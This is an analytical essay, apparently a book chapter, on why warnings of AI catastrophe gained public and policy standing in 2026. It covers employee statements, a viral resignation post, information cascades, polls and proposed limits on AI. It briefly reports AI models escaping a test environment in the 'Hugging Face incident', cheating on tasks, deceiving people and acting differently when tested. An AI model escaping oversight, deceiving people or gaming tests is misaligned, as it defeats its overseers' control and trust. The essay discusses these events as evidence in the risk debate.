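*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, appeared in July 2026. It warned that AI progress might soon speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress, because no company or country would want to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

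The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The statement does not mention extinction, though some signatories did in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". As with the 2023 statement, the careful wording probably helped attract signatures from people with different fears.

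On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, published a post accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he was a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. Many much more senior people had already said similar things, but far more people saw his post.

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
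| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | 142 million in two days |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, collected the earlier figures and looked for what had changed. One difference was that people still working at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he also said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

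Lichtenberg's main explanation was public anger about data centres. Opinion on them was evenly divided until early 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September about 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one nearby, and 77 per cent feared higher electricity prices. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, his warning could not draw on such anger. But opinion was already turning when Sharma resigned in February, and few people noticed him.

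The Hugging Face incident, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment, also happened between Sharma's post and Coxon's and gave people a concrete example of AI systems out of control. Coxon and Hubinger also gave short timescales, and Hubinger gave a number. With one viral post and so many differences, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered, and some of the post's success may have been luck.

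Politicians of both parties responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who wants America to beat China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell" and said AI needed guardrails. Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first".

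Elon Musk called the episode a psy op, although Axios notes that he had put the risk as high as 20 per cent. By contrast, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

### Why 142 million views are not evidence

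The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "availability cascade" for the spread of a belief through repetition. Repetition makes the belief easy to remember, and people often judge a thing more probable when it comes to mind easily. They then repeat it to others, partly because disagreeing has become awkward. The belief may be true or false, as Lichtenberg points out, so a cascade is no reason to reject Coxon's warning.

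In a related model, the information cascade, agreement can grow without new evidence. In one example, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person's own judgement about it is right 60 per cent of the time. People announce their opinions one at a time, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own judgement.

If the first two people say the claim is true, the third should agree even if her own judgement is that it is false, because she has two opinions against one. The fourth person knows this, learns nothing from the third, and is in the same position. Everyone after that agrees too. However many people join in, only the first two have contributed any information, and the probability that the claim is true stays at:

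0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 69 per cent

If a thousand people had judged the claim separately and all agreed with it, it would almost certainly be true. Real audiences don't meet these conditions, and a view of a post on X is even weaker evidence than an opinion, since view counts include people who thought Coxon was wrong.

Hubinger's and Benton's support is better evidence than the number of views because both men know things the public does not. They could confirm that people at Anthropic really hold these fears, and Hubinger could say whether the company has a plan, but this knowledge does not establish whether the fears are correct. The two also share an employer with Coxon and have probably read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

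### Polls and promises

Most Americans now want AI to develop more slowly. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fewer than half thought it very important to compete with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

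These answers don't show how many people expect a catastrophe. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he could sincerely have chosen "too fast" and "human control" without thinking about extinction. Anyone assessing the standing of the extinction claim needs to know which fear lies behind the answers, even if a politician who supports limits on AI doesn't need to know which fear produced a vote.

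The polls also came after Coxon's post, so they can't show how much he changed anyone's mind. They do show that a government could slow AI without offending most voters. President Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that companies could easily manipulate this measure. The proposal is a sign that OpenAI now considers the danger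 respectable to discuss, though nothing yet obliges the company to keep to a limit.

On the same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. The compact depends on countries that have so far disagreed. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which can begin work at once. He has indicated that international principles should come before the British law that a parliamentary committee asked for in September.

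### AI's score on the conditions for standing

The previous section compared other warnings on eight conditions that might explain why some gained standing. The table scores warnings of AI catastrophe on the same conditions, and a "yes" again counts in the warning's favour.

| Condition | AI in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has observed the hazard | No | Accidents and misuse, but no catastrophe |
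| Others can measure a key quantity | Partly | Abilities and behaviour in tests, but not the chance of losing control for good |
| Independent or sceptical groups agree | Partly | Agreement about many test results, but not about what they imply |
| An official body assesses it | Yes | The *International AI Safety Report* |
| Scientists can withdraw false alarms | Partly | Some forecasters revise their numbers in public, but no common procedure exists |
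| The remedy is cheap relative to the threat | Partly | Testing is cheap and a long halt would be expensive |
| No organised opponents have much to lose | No | AI companies and their investors |
| The finding is separate from policy demands | Partly | Surveys and official reports are, campaigns and resignation posts are not |
| **Scientific standing** | Medium | Many researchers study the claim and many think it speculative |
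| **Policy standing** | Medium | Institutes, reports and some laws, with uneven support |

AI's profile differs from that of climate tipping points only in the first row. Geologists have found traces of abrupt changes in past climates, but superintelligent AI has no known precedent. Tipping points still have higher scientific standing, probably because even scientists who dispute the thresholds use the same physics of ice and oceans. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's goals develop or how much power a given ability would bring.

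Experiments and incidents support part of the claim. Models have cheated on tasks, deceived people and behaved differently when they recognised a test, and the Hugging Face incident shows that such behaviour also occurs outside experiments. This is good evidence that developers can't yet reliably make their systems behave as intended, and that safeguards sometimes fail. The systems' growing skill at hacking also makes serious misuse more plausible.

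The later steps towards extinction have much less support. A model that breaks out of a test environment does not necessarily have a goal it will pursue for months, and one that breaks into another company's computers may not survive a determined effort to shut it down. The incidents so far have left people in control, as someone who trusts in checkpoints would expect. Someone who expects a catastrophe could answer that more capable systems will be harder to stop. Both sides can explain the incidents, so they do little to settle the disagreement.

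### Did the labels delay policy?

Words such as "cult" and "doomer" do not seem to have kept governments from acting, since governments were not least active when those words were used most. Marc Andreessen published his essay on the "apocalypse cult" in June 2023, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley declaration five months later. In 2026, critics were still calling people doomers when Cruz and other politicians asked for new safeguards.

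The 2025 reversal fits a change in interests better than a change in evidence. The evidence about models' behaviour had not become more reassuring, but the United States had a new president whose advisers favoured light regulation and wanted to stay ahead of China. Officials had reasons of their own to prefer this policy, but the word "doomer" may have made it easier to defend, and Sacks's choice of the word suggests that he thought so.

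*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed American national security leaders and found that 61 per cent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for pushing on to maintain American leadership in AI. These respondents, too, had clearly not dismissed the danger as superstition. Yet one respondent expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat" because of domestic pressure to deregulate. The survey closed before several incidents in which companies lost control of their models.

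Weak evidence also explains some of the delay. In 2020 Critch and Krueger themselves wrote that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk. A government that waited for better tests before restricting a large industry may have been worried about the economy rather than about looking foolish.

The labels probably had more effect on researchers, particularly before 2023. Critch and Krueger's remark about academics and science fiction suggests this, as does the Center for AI Safety's belief that people needed help to speak up. If ridicule led some scientists to avoid the subject for years, it left governments with fewer studies to use in 2023, and so would have slowed policy without changing any official's mind. Nobody has measured how many scientists avoided the subject, or why.
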